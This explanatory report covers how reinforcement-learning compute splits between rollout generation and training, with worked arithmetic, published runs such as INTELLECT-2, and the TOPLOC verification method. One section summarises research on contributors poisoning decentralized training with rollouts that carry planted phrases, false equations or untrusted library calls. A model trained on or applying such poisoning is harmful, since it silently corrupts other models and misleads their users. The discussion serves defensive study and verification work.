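# Counting reinforcement-learning compute when rollouts are generated on remote inference fleets

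## How reinforcement learning splits into generating and updating

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts at a task. A program or a second model scores each attempt, and the training procedure changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models use reinforcement learning after pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text from a fixed collection, mainly to improve reasoning, programming and tool use. Unlike in pre-training, the model has to generate its training data during the run, and it has to keep generating new data because each update changes the model.

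A reinforcement-learning run involves two kinds of work. One group of machines, the rollout fleet, generates rollouts, which are the model's attempts at tasks. Each rollout includes the attempt's tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) and any use of tools. Another group, the trainer, uses the rollouts to calculate how the model's weights should change, then updates them. The two groups can be on different continents. Miahi, in *RL Post-Training on Macs*, describes a run by the company Pluralis in which 14 Macs in Paris, Zurich, Dublin and Toronto generated the rollouts for a model with 8.3 billion parameters, while a single Nvidia B200 chip overseas did the training. A law or treaty that limits training compute must therefore specify whether compute used to generate rollouts counts. An inspector, whether a regulator, an auditor or a treaty body, must also be able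 to show that machines like the Macs and the B200 are part of the same training run.

### One training step

A training step starts with a batch of prompts, such as math problems or programming tasks. The policy, meaning the model in training at a given version of its weights, generates several rollouts for each prompt. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of 16 open-source training libraries, uses 64 prompts with eight rollouts each, or 512 rollouts, as a typical batch. Generation is slow because a language model writes one token at a time and needs a pass through the whole network for each. Rollouts that use tools also have to wait for the tools to respond.

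Each rollout then receives a reward. If the task has a checkable answer, a program compares the rollout with the known solution or runs the tests. Otherwise the score comes from a reward model, which is a separate network that judges answers, or from the preferences of human raters. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, then compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt by subtracting the group's mean reward from the rollout's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's "advantage". Suppose two of eight rollouts succeed, with reward 1, and six fail, with reward 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure one of about −0.6. The update makes the tokens of the successes more probable and those of the failures less probable. If all eight succeed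 or all eight fail, every advantage is zero. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, call such a group degenerate, because the fleet has used the full compute to generate it but the policy learns nothing from it. Some trainers drop these groups, and their rollouts then count as discarded rollouts, meaning rollouts that a fleet generated but no weight update used.

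The trainer now runs the kept rollouts through the model again. Usually it first rescores them with a forward pass that records each token's probability under the policy that generated it, or under a frozen reference copy that the policy should stay close to. The fleet's software has already computed its own probabilities, but as Gholipour and colleagues point out, it and the trainer's software can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights, and the difference distorts the update. The trainer then runs a forward and a backward pass to compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each weight, and updates the weights. Finally, it sends the updated weights to the rollout fleet, a step called weight sync.

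### Synchronous and asynchronous operation

In synchronous operation, the two phases alternate, so the trainer is idle during generation and the fleet is idle during the update. Hugging Face estimates that generating 512 rollouts of 32,000 tokens each with a 32-billion-parameter model takes 3.7 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip and about 28 minutes on eight. Uneven rollout lengths add to the idle time, because a batch is complete only when its slowest rollout finishes. *Laminar* (Sheng, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports tasks in which the 99th-percentile rollout is ten times as long as the median, which leaves most of the fleet idle toward the end of a batch.

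Asynchronous operation removes most of the waiting. The fleet generates continuously and puts finished rollouts into a buffer, while the trainer draws from the buffer, updates, and sends out new weights. This introduces staleness, the number of updates by which a rollout's policy lags behind the trainer. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the usual lag at two to five steps. A looser limit on staleness reduces waiting further, but the trainer then learns from rollouts generated by a model it has already replaced, and Sheng and colleagues warn that this can slow or spoil convergence. They treat the limit as a setting to tune for each task, and the right value may change during a run as rollouts grow longer.

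Developers have several remedies for staleness and often combine them. They can cap the buffer so that no rollout falls far behind the current policy. They can reweight each stale token by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it, usually with a limit on the ratio. They can also tag each rollout with a version number and drop those past an age limit. Hugging Face rates this method as simple and correct but wasteful, since the dropped rollouts have already used compute. Some systems replace the weights mid-rollout, so that a single rollout contains tokens from several versions of the policy.

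### Why generation tolerates distance

Each of a trainer's chips processes part of the batch, and the chips must combine their gradients, which are about as large as the model itself, before the weights can change. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), a survey of decentralised training, reports that the links between chips carry over 500 gigabytes per second inside a server and over 200 gigabits per second inside a cluster. Between distant data centres, the rate can fall to hundreds of megabits per second. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, calculate that chips that compute for 4 seconds per batch and then synchronise for 60 seconds over the public internet do useful work 6.25% of the time. Epoch AI calculates that synchronising after every batch over home connections with 60 megabits per second of upload would take about 5,000 years to train a model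 like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters.

Any site that can run the model can generate rollouts without exchanging data with other sites, because each rollout is independent of the rest. The site sends back little more than text. At eight bytes per token, four for its identity and four for its probability, 10 trillion tokens of rollouts come to 80 terabytes. Sending that much in 100 days would take a steady 75 megabits per second, not far above the home upload speed in Epoch AI's example.

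Sending new weights to the inference fleet involves more data than sending rollouts back to the trainer. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes, and every site in the fleet needs each new version. Sending one copy takes 160 seconds at 10 gigabits per second, or about an hour and a half at 300 megabits per second. *AuroraRL* (2026), which presents a training system for scattered chips, names sending the full weights at every step as a main obstacle on slow networks. Asynchronous operation reduces the time spent waiting because the fleet can keep generating with the old weights while the new ones arrive. Both *AuroraRL* and *RollArt* (2025), which presents another system of this kind, depend on that overlap. Sending a weight delta, a compressed file containing only the weights that changed since the last version, reduces the amount of data transferred.

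For now, generating is much easier to distribute across clusters than updating, though the difference is one of degree. Newer methods let separate clusters train on their own for hundreds of steps before combining results. In an example from Kryś and colleagues, synchronising every 500 steps raises the share of time spent on useful work from 6.25% to over 97%. But model quality falls as the number of clusters grows. Epoch AI reads the experiments as showing that going from one cluster to eight hurts quality as much as dividing the training compute by 1.5.

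### What compute thresholds are for

Several rules use training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that count toward a model's training total, to pick out models that deserve attention. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that more compute tends to bring more capability and so more risk, that a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and that an outsider such as a cloud provider can check it. They recommend the threshold as a first filter that brings a model to a regulator's notice and triggers closer tests, and they warn against treating it as a measure of danger in itself. The European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP.

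Heim and Koessler would have counted only pre-training compute, for two reasons that were sensible in 2024. Fine-tuning and other post-training usually used around 1% as much compute as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew apart from a small robotics model. The known scaling laws, which relate compute to performance, also covered only pre-training. Neither reason holds up as well now. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe reinforcement learning as the new frontier of scaling, and Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, dating the change of focus to 2024. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) have since fitted a law that predicts performance from pre-training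 and reinforcement-learning compute together, including rollouts. Their result is preliminary because the evidence comes mostly from chess models of at most a billion parameters.

If a total omits rollouts, two models can have the same declared figure even though one took far more compute, and a developer near a threshold has a reason to shift compute into rollouts. Researchers disagree on what to include. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), for example, leaves generation out of its reinforcement-learning totals. Counting every rollout also has a weakness, because the operations spent on generation do not track capability consistently. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) cut training FLOP by up to 47.3% at about the same performance by stopping rollouts once a small model could predict their outcome with high confidence.

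### The arithmetic

How much compute goes uncounted depends on how many rollouts the trainer keeps. In a dense model, which uses all N of its parameters for every token, a forward pass takes about 2N FLOP per token because each parameter enters one multiplication and one addition. A backward pass takes about 4N because it computes gradients for the signals between layers as well as for the weights. Together they take about 6N, the standard figure for training. Generation takes about 2N per token because the inference software stores its intermediate results for earlier tokens and does not recompute them. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) uses the same approximation.

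Now let the fleet generate T tokens, of which the trainer keeps a fraction k:

- generating all the tokens costs 2NT;
- rescoring the kept tokens costs 2NkT;
- updating on the kept tokens costs 6NkT.

The sum is 2NT(1 + 4k), and rollouts account for 1/(1 + 4k) of it. If the trainer keeps everything (k = 1), the rollout share is 20%. It rises to 50% at k = 0.25 and 71% at k = 0.1. N and T cancel out, so under these assumptions the share does not depend on model size. Reusing each rollout for several updates in effect raises k above 1, which lowers the share below 20%.

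Published accounts differ mainly over rescoring. Shen and colleagues count 10N per token with one pass through a reference model and 8N without it, and *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also gives 8N. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives 10N, or 12N if the trainer computes the old policy's probabilities in a separate pass. These figures assume that the trainer keeps every token. At k = 0.25, the rollout share is 57% with no rescoring pass and 44% with two, so rescoring affects the share much less than k does. Hard problems lower k sharply. According to *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), a model that needs R attempts of D tokens before one is correct uses 2RND to generate that solution. With R at 100, generation takes 200ND and the update on the single correct attempt takes 6ND.

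The formula omits several sources of compute. Attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones, takes more compute as the context grows, and *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025) adds a term for it that rises with the ratio of sequence length to the width of the model's layers. Long rollouts therefore take more than 2N FLOPs per token. Updates on them also take more compute, so the formula's error is larger for the total than for the split between generating and updating. Tools use compute too, and the model may have to reprocess its growing context after a tool returns its result. Reward models and judge models run forward passes that most estimates ignore; *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* excludes them, although some of its responses needed two judge calls each. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for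 any one token, N must be the number of active parameters.

Published figures for generation's share of step time, often well over half, also cannot be used as its share of FLOP. Epoch AI points out that memory speed, not arithmetic, limits generation, so a rollout fleet can take up most of a run's chip-hours while performing a minority of its operations.

### The example run

The example run is invented and uses round numbers, so that any counting rule can be tried on it. A developer pre-trains a dense model of 100 billion parameters on 12.5 trillion tokens. The rollout fleet then generates 10 trillion tokens. The trainer keeps a quarter of them, rescores the kept tokens once and updates on them once.

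| Work | Machines | Tokens | FLOP per token | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Trainer | 12.5 trillion | 6N | 7.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Generating the rollouts that the trainer keeps | Rollout fleet | 2.5 trillion | 2N | 0.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Generating the discarded rollouts | Rollout fleet | 7.5 trillion | 2N | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Rescoring | Trainer | 2.5 trillion | 2N | 0.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Updating | Trainer | 2.5 trillion | 6N | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |

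The example run totals 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP without rollouts and 1.15 × 10²⁵ with them, so whether it exceeds a threshold of 10²⁵ depends on whether rollouts are counted. Generation accounts for half of the reinforcement-learning compute but only 17% of the total. The example is deliberately close to the threshold, and its figures in the table are assumed to be exact. A real developer this close could not rely on the formula and would have to measure, because an extra 6% for attention would push even the smaller total past 10²⁵.

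## How much of the compute goes into rollouts

In the example run, the rollout fleet and the trainer each perform 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP during reinforcement learning. Developers who publish their own runs seldom give totals in FLOP and usually report how many GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) they assigned to each side. In the runs below with published counts, the fleet had 75% to 84% of the GPUs. Its share of the FLOP was probably much smaller, because memory speed limits generation.

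### GPUs on each side in published runs

Mellum 2 is a coding model from the software company JetBrains, with 12 billion parameters, 2.5 billion of them active for each token. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes a single cluster of Nvidia H200 servers that JetBrains divided at launch into a small group for training and a larger one for generating rollouts. The report doesn't give the size of either group, but its settings allow an estimate of the split in FLOP. Each update uses 4,096 rollouts, 16 for each of 256 prompts. The fleet generates about 1.5 times as many as the trainer needs, and the trainer drops groups in which every rollout received the same reward. If the trainer keeps two-thirds of the rollouts (k = 2/3), and the discarded ones are as long as the rest, the formula 1/(1 + 4k) puts the rollout share at 27% of reinforcement-learning FLOP.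 The generating servers therefore probably did less of the arithmetic than the training servers, even though there were more of them.

Alibaba used the system in *RollArt* to train a much larger mixture-of-experts model for its product Qoder. The run lasted a week on more than 3,000 GPUs, with five generating rollouts for every one training. Even so, the trainer often ran out of data, and waiting for finished rollouts took up to 62% of an iteration. One cause was that response lengths were uneven, with the longest response in every step more than five times the mean.

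The fullest account of a large run is the AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters, 23.4 billion of them active. Reinforcement learning took about four weeks on roughly 10,500 Nvidia GB300 GPUs. Reflection resized the trainer several times, and the ratio of generating GPUs to training GPUs ranged from 3.9 to 5.4. The fleet ran up to 110,000 rollouts at once. Half the rollouts finished within about 12 minutes, but roughly one update in five included a rollout that had taken more than six hours.

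| Run | Parameters | GPUs training | GPUs generating | Share generating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RollArt*, experiments | 8 to 32 billion | 32 | 96 | 75% |
| *RollArt*, production | Hundreds of billions | About 500 | About 2,500 | 83% |
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, largest configuration | 501 billion | 1,920 | 8,576 | 82% |

These counts leave out some of the machines that rollouts need. Beam's rollouts ran their commands in sandboxes (isolated environments for executing code), which Reflection spread over more than 20 clusters in four regions. The counts also include time when the GPUs did little. *RollArt* reports that, in training an 8-billion-parameter model on software tasks, text generation took 54% of an average step, the update 23%, and preparing the software environments 15%.

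### Why generating uses GPUs less fully

A GPU has to read the model's weights from memory each time it produces a token. At two bytes and two operations per weight, generating a single rollout takes about one operation per byte read. *RollArt* lists the Nvidia H800 as capable of 989.5 trillion operations per second and 3.35 trillion bytes read per second, or about 295 operations per byte. Generating one rollout at a time would therefore use about 0.3% of the GPU's arithmetic capacity.

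Generating many rollouts together helps because each read of the weights then serves all of them. An H800 fleet would need about 295 rollouts in progress per copy of the model before arithmetic became the limit. That number is hard to reach with long rollouts, because each one needs its own store of intermediate results, which takes up memory and which the GPU has to read for every new token.

Mixture-of-experts models need even larger batches. Most of Beam's layers have 256 experts, or sub-networks, and each token uses eight of them, so on average one token in 32 reaches a given expert. The fleet therefore needs to generate 32 times as many rollouts at once to do the same amount of computation each time it reads an expert's weights. The trainer doesn't have this problem because it starts from finished rollouts and can process thousands of tokens at once.

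Measured speeds fit this account. Hugging Face cites tests in which one H100 generated about 6,300 tokens per second with a 7-billion-parameter model and 1,200 with a 32-billion-parameter one. At 2N FLOP per token, those speeds are 8% to 9% of the chip's peak. Reflection tested Beam with 8,192-token prompts and 1,024-token answers. At 16-bit precision and 50 tokens per second per user, each GPU produced 211 output tokens per second, which is about 4% of peak when prompt tokens are also counted. A rollout fleet could do better because it has no user waiting and can run larger batches.

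Arithmetic speed matters more when rollouts involve tool use, because the fleet can process a tool's output in parallel, much as a trainer does. *RollArt* compares two H800s with six H20s, a cheaper Nvidia chip that has 15% of the H800's arithmetic speed but slightly more memory bandwidth. The two sets cost about the same. On mathematics tasks with few turns and long answers, the H20s took 49% to 79% of the H800s' time, although their combined peak speed was less than half as high. On a game with many turns, the H800s were faster, taking as little as 53% of the H20s' time.

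The choice of chip therefore affects any count in GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour). About three H20s cost the same as one H800. Moving generation from H800s to H20s can multiply the GPU-hours without changing the number of tokens or the FLOP needed to generate them.

### The example run in GPU-hours

Suppose that every chip in the example run has a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about that of an H100, and that the fleet uses 10% of the peak and the trainer 40%. Each fleet chip then performs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so generating the rollouts takes 2 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or 5.6 million GPU-hours. The trainer does the same amount of arithmetic in 1.4 million GPU-hours. If reinforcement learning lasts 60 days, the developer needs about 3,900 chips to generate rollouts and 970 to rescore them and update the model.

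With pre-training also at 40%, the whole run divides as follows:

| Work | FLOP | Share of FLOP | GPU-hours | Share of GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.5 × 10²⁴ | 65% | 5.2 million | 43% |
| Generating rollouts | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 17% | 5.6 million | 46% |
| Rescoring and updating | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 17% | 1.4 million | 11% |

Leaving out rollouts would remove about a sixth of the total in FLOP, but nearly half of it in GPU-hours.

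The example's ratio of four generating chips to one training chip is close to those of Alibaba and Reflection. This does not confirm the assumed utilization, because other combinations of assumptions give the same ratio. Beam's largest configuration had about 4.5 generating GPUs for each training GPU. If the training GPUs ran at four times the fleet's utilization, as in the example, rollouts accounted for 53% of the reinforcement-learning FLOP. The share would be 69% at twice the fleet's utilization and 36% at eight times.

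The 40% for training may also be too high for a model of this kind. Reflection measured 21% in steady pre-training. In a later stage that taught the model to handle long texts, the figure fell to 13.7% with contexts of 32,000 tokens and to 7.7% with 512,000. An inspector who knows only how many chips each side had can therefore, at best, put rough bounds on the rollout FLOP, and would need token counts or measured utilization to get a usable total.

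The formula covers only generated tokens, so it leaves out the compute used to process input. For much of Beam's run, the fleet processed more new input tokens than it generated, even though it reused stored results for over 94% of its input. Each new input token takes about 2N FLOP, as does each generated token, so counting only generated tokens would have missed more than half of the fleet's operations during those periods. The new input included tool outputs and, after each weight sync, the whole earlier context of a rollout, which the fleet recomputed at the rollout's next turn.

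### Reinforcement learning's share of total training

In 2024, post-training usually added about 1% to pre-training compute, but that figure is no longer a safe guide. Epoch AI estimated that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, took about 20% as much compute as pre-training. Open reports from 2026 show that the proportion now varies widely between developers.

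Mellum 2, like earlier models, used little compute for reinforcement learning compared with pre-training. JetBrains trained two versions separately, one that answers directly and one that reasons first. The direct version went through 500 updates with a limit of 16,384 tokens per rollout. Even if every rollout had reached the limit, the trainer would have processed 34 billion tokens, against 10.65 trillion in pre-training. Including rescoring and discarded rollouts, reinforcement learning for this version used at most about 0.6% as many FLOP as pre-training. For the reasoning version, which had 100 updates and a limit of 40,960 tokens, the figure is at most about 0.3%.

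Beam is at the other extreme. Pre-training used 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, or 3.2 million GPU-hours. Reinforcement learning used up to 7.1 million, if the largest configuration ran for the full four weeks. On that assumption, reinforcement learning accounts for 69% of the two stages' combined GPU-hours, and the rollout fleet alone used more than pre-training.

In FLOP, the order is probably reversed. Pre-training on 23.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6N rule. A rough figure for reinforcement learning follows from three assumptions:

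- The 1,920 training GPUs ran for four weeks at 10% of their peak, a value between Reflection's two long-context measurements. That gives 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the updates.
- The fleet processed one token of new input for each token it generated, so it performed 4N FLOP per generated token, against 6N for an update.
- The trainer kept every rollout, and tool outputs added little to what it had to process.

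The fleet then adds about 0.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This brings reinforcement learning to about half the compute of pre-training, or a third of the combined total. The estimate would rise with discarded rollouts and fall with time the trainer spent waiting, and Reflection did discard rollouts that missed their deadlines. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but the gap between a third of the FLOP and two-thirds of the GPU-hours is large enough to matter for any rule that has to choose a unit.

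Beam is probably not typical of open models, since Reflection believes its run was among the largest by any open developer. But the company found that Beam's scores were still rising when the reinforcement learning run ended, which gives it and its competitors a reason to use more compute.

No comparable figures exist for the leading closed models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do not publish their parameter counts, the number of tokens generated in reinforcement learning, or how they divide chips between generating rollouts and updating the model. Outsiders can estimate a company's total computing capacity, but they can infer little about rollouts from it, because the same kinds of chips also serve customers.

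## INTELLECT-2: rollouts from volunteers' machines

JetBrains, Alibaba and Reflection ran their own rollout fleets, but in 2025 the startup Prime Intellect used rollouts that volunteers around the world generated on their own machines. It used them to train INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, while Prime Intellect ran the trainer on a cluster it trusted. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes two weeks of training runs with this arrangement. The runs started from QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba that had already gone through reinforcement learning, and trained it further with GRPO on 285,000 problems, about nine-tenths of them in mathematics and the rest in programming.

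### One rollout from start to finish

A contributor installs Prime Intellect's worker software, which checks the machine's GPU, memory and connection and registers it on a blockchain-style ledger. A central program, the orchestrator, then sends the machine a signed invitation. After that, the machine regularly signals that it is running, and the orchestrator replies with tasks.

To generate rollouts, a contributor's machine needs the current weights, a 62-gigabyte file. Prime Intellect's SHARDCAST software sends the file through a network of relay servers. It splits the file into pieces so that contributors can start downloading before a relay has the whole file. The contributor's software reassembles the pieces and computes a SHA-256 checksum, a short value that changes if any part of the file changes. If it differs from the trainer's checksum, the software discards the file and tries the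 next version, because downloading the same version again would probably finish too late to be useful. The relays keep only the last five versions.

The machine then queries a counter to find which training step still needs rollouts. A formula selects the machine's problems using its ledger address, the step number and the number of files it has already submitted for that step. Anyone who knows these three values can repeat the selection, so a contributor who picked only easy problems would be found out. While the machine generates rollouts, its software also uses a method called TOPLOC to produce a proof of the computation, which slows generation by about 1%.

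The contributor uploads the finished file, and a validator, a checking machine that Prime Intellect trusts, accepts or rejects it. According to Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025), submitting an invalid file gets the contributor's machine removed from the pool. The trainer reads only accepted files and collects 4,096 rollouts, 16 for each of 256 problems, replacing any group in which every rollout received the same reward. It then rescores the batch and makes eight weight updates with 512 rollouts each. SHARDCAST sends out the updated weights.

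### Timing and staleness

Sending a new version to all contributors took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits per second. In an experiment with short answers, the first finished file arrived about 10 minutes after the broadcast. Checks usually took validators less than a minute each. The trainer had enough accepted rollouts for a batch after 22 minutes, and processing a batch also took 22 minutes. In the main run, with target lengths of up to 10,000 tokens, collecting a batch took 29 minutes and processing it took 21. Jaghouar and colleagues report that the trainer was rarely idle in either case.

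Contributors generated rollouts with weights from two steps earlier. Each step had eight updates, so these weights were about 16 updates old when training on the rollouts began. In a preliminary test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a 2,048-token context, delays of up to four steps did not slow learning compared with synchronous training. This is weak evidence for a model 20 times as large with a 32,000-token context.

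### Compute and results

Jaghouar and colleagues write that inference took about 4.5 times as much compute as training, and elsewhere give the ratio as about four. They expect it to rise as developers train on harder problems. In the example run, where the rollout fleet and the trainer do equal work during reinforcement learning, a ratio of 4.5 would raise the fleet's compute from 2 × 10²⁴ to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The whole run would then take 1.85 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but a count without rollouts would still give 9.5 × 10²⁴.

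The published ratio, however, is hard to interpret. At 2N FLOP for each generated token and 8N for each token the trainer rescores and learns from, a ratio of 4.5 means the trainer used only one generated token in 18. Filtering could have removed the other 17. But if the ratio compares the machines' peak capacity, it overstates the fleet's share, as GPU counts do. An inspector given such a figure would have to ask how the developer calculated it.

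Either way, INTELLECT-2 was far too small to matter for current thresholds. If 21-minute steps had run back to back for the full two weeks, with every rollout at the maximum length, training and inference together would have used about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, a fiftieth of 10²⁵. This excludes the compute that Alibaba had already used for QwQ-32B.

The gains over QwQ-32B were also small:

| Benchmark | Subject | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
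|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | Programming | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83.4 | 81.5 |

AIME has 30 problems a year, so the largest gain is less than one problem. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the modest results to the starting model, which had little left to gain from more training of the same kind. The model also failed to learn to keep to a requested answer length, which was one of the goals. The run showed that a trainer can use rollouts from strangers' machines, but it is weak evidence of how much capability a developer could gain this way.

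### How TOPLOC works

A contributor could save money by running a smaller model and submitting its output as that of the required model. In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) present a way to detect this using the model's final hidden state, the list of numbers that the last layer produces before the model picks a token. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models they tested, the list has 4,096 numbers. Running the same text through another model, or through the same model with a different prompt, would produce different numbers.

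A validator cannot simply compare cryptographic hashes of these lists. GPUs round intermediate results differently depending on the chip, the software and the order of operations, and the smallest difference changes a hash completely. TOPLOC therefore needs a record that tolerates small errors but not large ones. Rounding affects small numbers most, so it keeps only the largest. For every 32 new tokens, the contributor's software does the following:

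1. It finds the 128 numbers with the largest magnitude in the hidden state and notes their positions.
2. It constructs a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, with a number's position as the input and its value as the output. The calculation uses whole numbers modulo a value m, which the software chooses so that no two positions coincide.
3. It stores m and the polynomial's 128 coefficients, which together take up 258 bytes. The full hidden states for 32 tokens would take up 262 kilobytes.

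The validator has the prompt, the finished text and the weights. It runs the whole text through the model in one pass, finds the 128 largest numbers at the same points, and uses the polynomial to look up what the contributor recorded for those positions. It then compares the exponent (the number's rough size) and the mantissa (its leading digits) of each pair of values. The proof fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. It also fails if, where the exponents agree, the mean difference between mantissas exceeds 10 or the median exceeds 8.

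### Error rates and cost

Ong and colleagues compared honest runs on two types of GPU, alone and in pairs, and with three software implementations of attention. Honest runs produced at most 28 mismatched exponents, under the limit of 38. Validating with a different model from the one that had generated the text produced at least 125 mismatches. Hidden additions to the prompt, even a short instruction to praise tacos, produced at least 67. The method also caught contributors who claimed 32-bit precision but used 16-bit. It made no errors in any of these tests.

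That record is less conclusive than it appears, because Ong and colleagues chose the limits after looking at the same measurements. The main comparisons used answers of 512 tokens. Errors grew only moderately up to 2,048 tokens, but INTELLECT-2 allowed 32,000. Running the model at 8-bit precision, a common shortcut, was detected by only a small margin. Ong and colleagues expect reliable detection only if both sides use the same hardware and attention software.

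TOPLOC takes far less time than cryptographic proof. On a model with 13 billion parameters, it added 0.26 milliseconds per token for the contributor, and validation took 81 milliseconds. The cryptographic method zkLLM took 986 seconds per token to produce a proof, or about 23 days for an answer of 2,000 tokens, and 803 seconds to check it. SVIP, which trains a separate network to recognise a model's output, checks faster than TOPLOC but accepted 3% of false claims and rejected over 4% of honest ones.

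Jaghouar and colleagues say that validation can be up to 100 times faster than generation. This saves only time, since the validator still performs about 2N FLOP per token. Checking every rollout in the example run would add 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which a counting rule would have to include or leave out. Prime Intellect reduced this compute by checking random samples. If validators check one file in ten, cheating loses on average once the penalty exceeds nine times the gain from an unchecked file.

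TOPLOC cannot detect a contributor who generates text with a small, fast model and then runs the correct model over it once to obtain valid hidden states. To catch this, INTELLECT-2's validator also checked how probable each token was under the correct model, since text from another model contains many tokens that the correct one would hardly ever choose. To catch contributors who cut rollouts short, the validator required each rollout to reach the maximum length or end where the model gave stopping a probability above 10%.

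### What the proofs could show an inspector

TOPLOC provides evidence that connects a distant machine's output to the trainer's weights, which an inspector needs to show that the machine belongs to a training run. Each INTELLECT-2 rollout belonged to a numbered step, and each step required a particular version of the weights. If the developer kept the files, an inspector could pick a rollout at random, load that version, repeat the validator's pass and check whether the numbers matched. The relays' limit of five versions would be too small for this, but a longer archive is affordable. In the example run, 1,000 versions of 200 gigabytes each would need 200 terabytes of storage.

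It is less certain that a match can identify the exact version. Ong and colleagues warn that slight weight changes from further training are much harder to detect than a change of model, and consecutive versions in reinforcement learning differ only slightly. The checksum identifies a version exactly, but it only confirms which file the contributor downloaded. A rough match would show that a site ran some version of the model. That might not be enough if the site also served a finished version to customers, because the inspector would then need to separate rollouts from ordinary use.

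A more serious limitation is that Prime Intellect designed its checks to protect an honest trainer from dishonest contributors, whereas an inspector has to consider that the trainer may be dishonest. The contributors' software produces the proofs, and the trainer's side collects them. A developer could run a second fleet without the proof software, or delete part of the archive, and every remaining proof would still pass. Inspection by replaying logged computation has the same gap, since inspectors can't replay what the developer didn't log. If the developer in the example run declared only the rollouts that its trainer kept, the declared total would fall by 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, from 1.15 × 10²⁵ to exactly 10²⁵.

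The proofs could still support a minimum estimate of the fleet's compute. Even a contributor who copies text from elsewhere has to run the full model over it to produce a valid proof, which takes about as many FLOP as generating it. If an inspector checks enough proofs and finds no duplicates, a reasonable lower bound is 2N FLOP times the number of accepted tokens, where N is the model's parameter count.

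### Contributors who poison the data

A text can be unsafe to train on even when there is proof that the right model processed it. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) studied how a dishonest minority can attack decentralized GRPO. In their setup, unlike in INTELLECT-2, every participant generates rollouts and also trains a copy of the model on everyone's rollouts. The malicious participants, usually one in four, submitted rollouts that had correct answers but also contained unwanted material, such as an irrelevant phrase, a false equation or a call to an untrusted software library.

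GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so rewarding a correct answer also reinforces any unwanted material in it. In the most effective attack, nearly all of the honest models' answers contained the planted phrase within about 40 updates. The attack on programming tasks was the least effective but still succeeded more than half the time. Another attack used correct but needlessly long solutions, and the honest models' answers more than doubled in length. These experiments used models with 1.5 billion parameters, plus a check at 3 billion, so they don't establish how well the attacks would work on large models.

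Blagoev and colleagues tested two defenses, neither of which stopped the long answers. The first rejects a rollout if any token is not among the model's 50 most probable at that point. It stopped the planted phrase and the software library, but not the false equation, which the model might have written itself. The second uses a separate 14-billion-parameter model to judge each rollout. It stopped the same two attacks, and the honest models eventually unlearned the false equation. But in a separate test, the judge also rejected about a quarter of the correct, honest solutions.

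INTELLECT-2's probability check resembles the first defense and would probably have similar blind spots. A developer that accepts rollouts from strangers therefore has to filter their content as well as verify the computation, and strict filters discard more rollouts. The long-answer attack would also affect a compute count, because a model that learns to write twice as much needs about twice the FLOP for each later rollout.

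### Later runs

Prime Intellect trained its next large model, INTELLECT-3, on one cluster instead of volunteers' machines. The model has 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for each token. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) reports that all the model's training took place over two months on the cluster's 512 Nvidia H200 GPUs. Reinforcement learning used 480 of them, 128 for the trainer and 352 for the rollout fleet. The fleet's share of these 480 GPUs, 73%, is close to the shares at Alibaba and Reflection.

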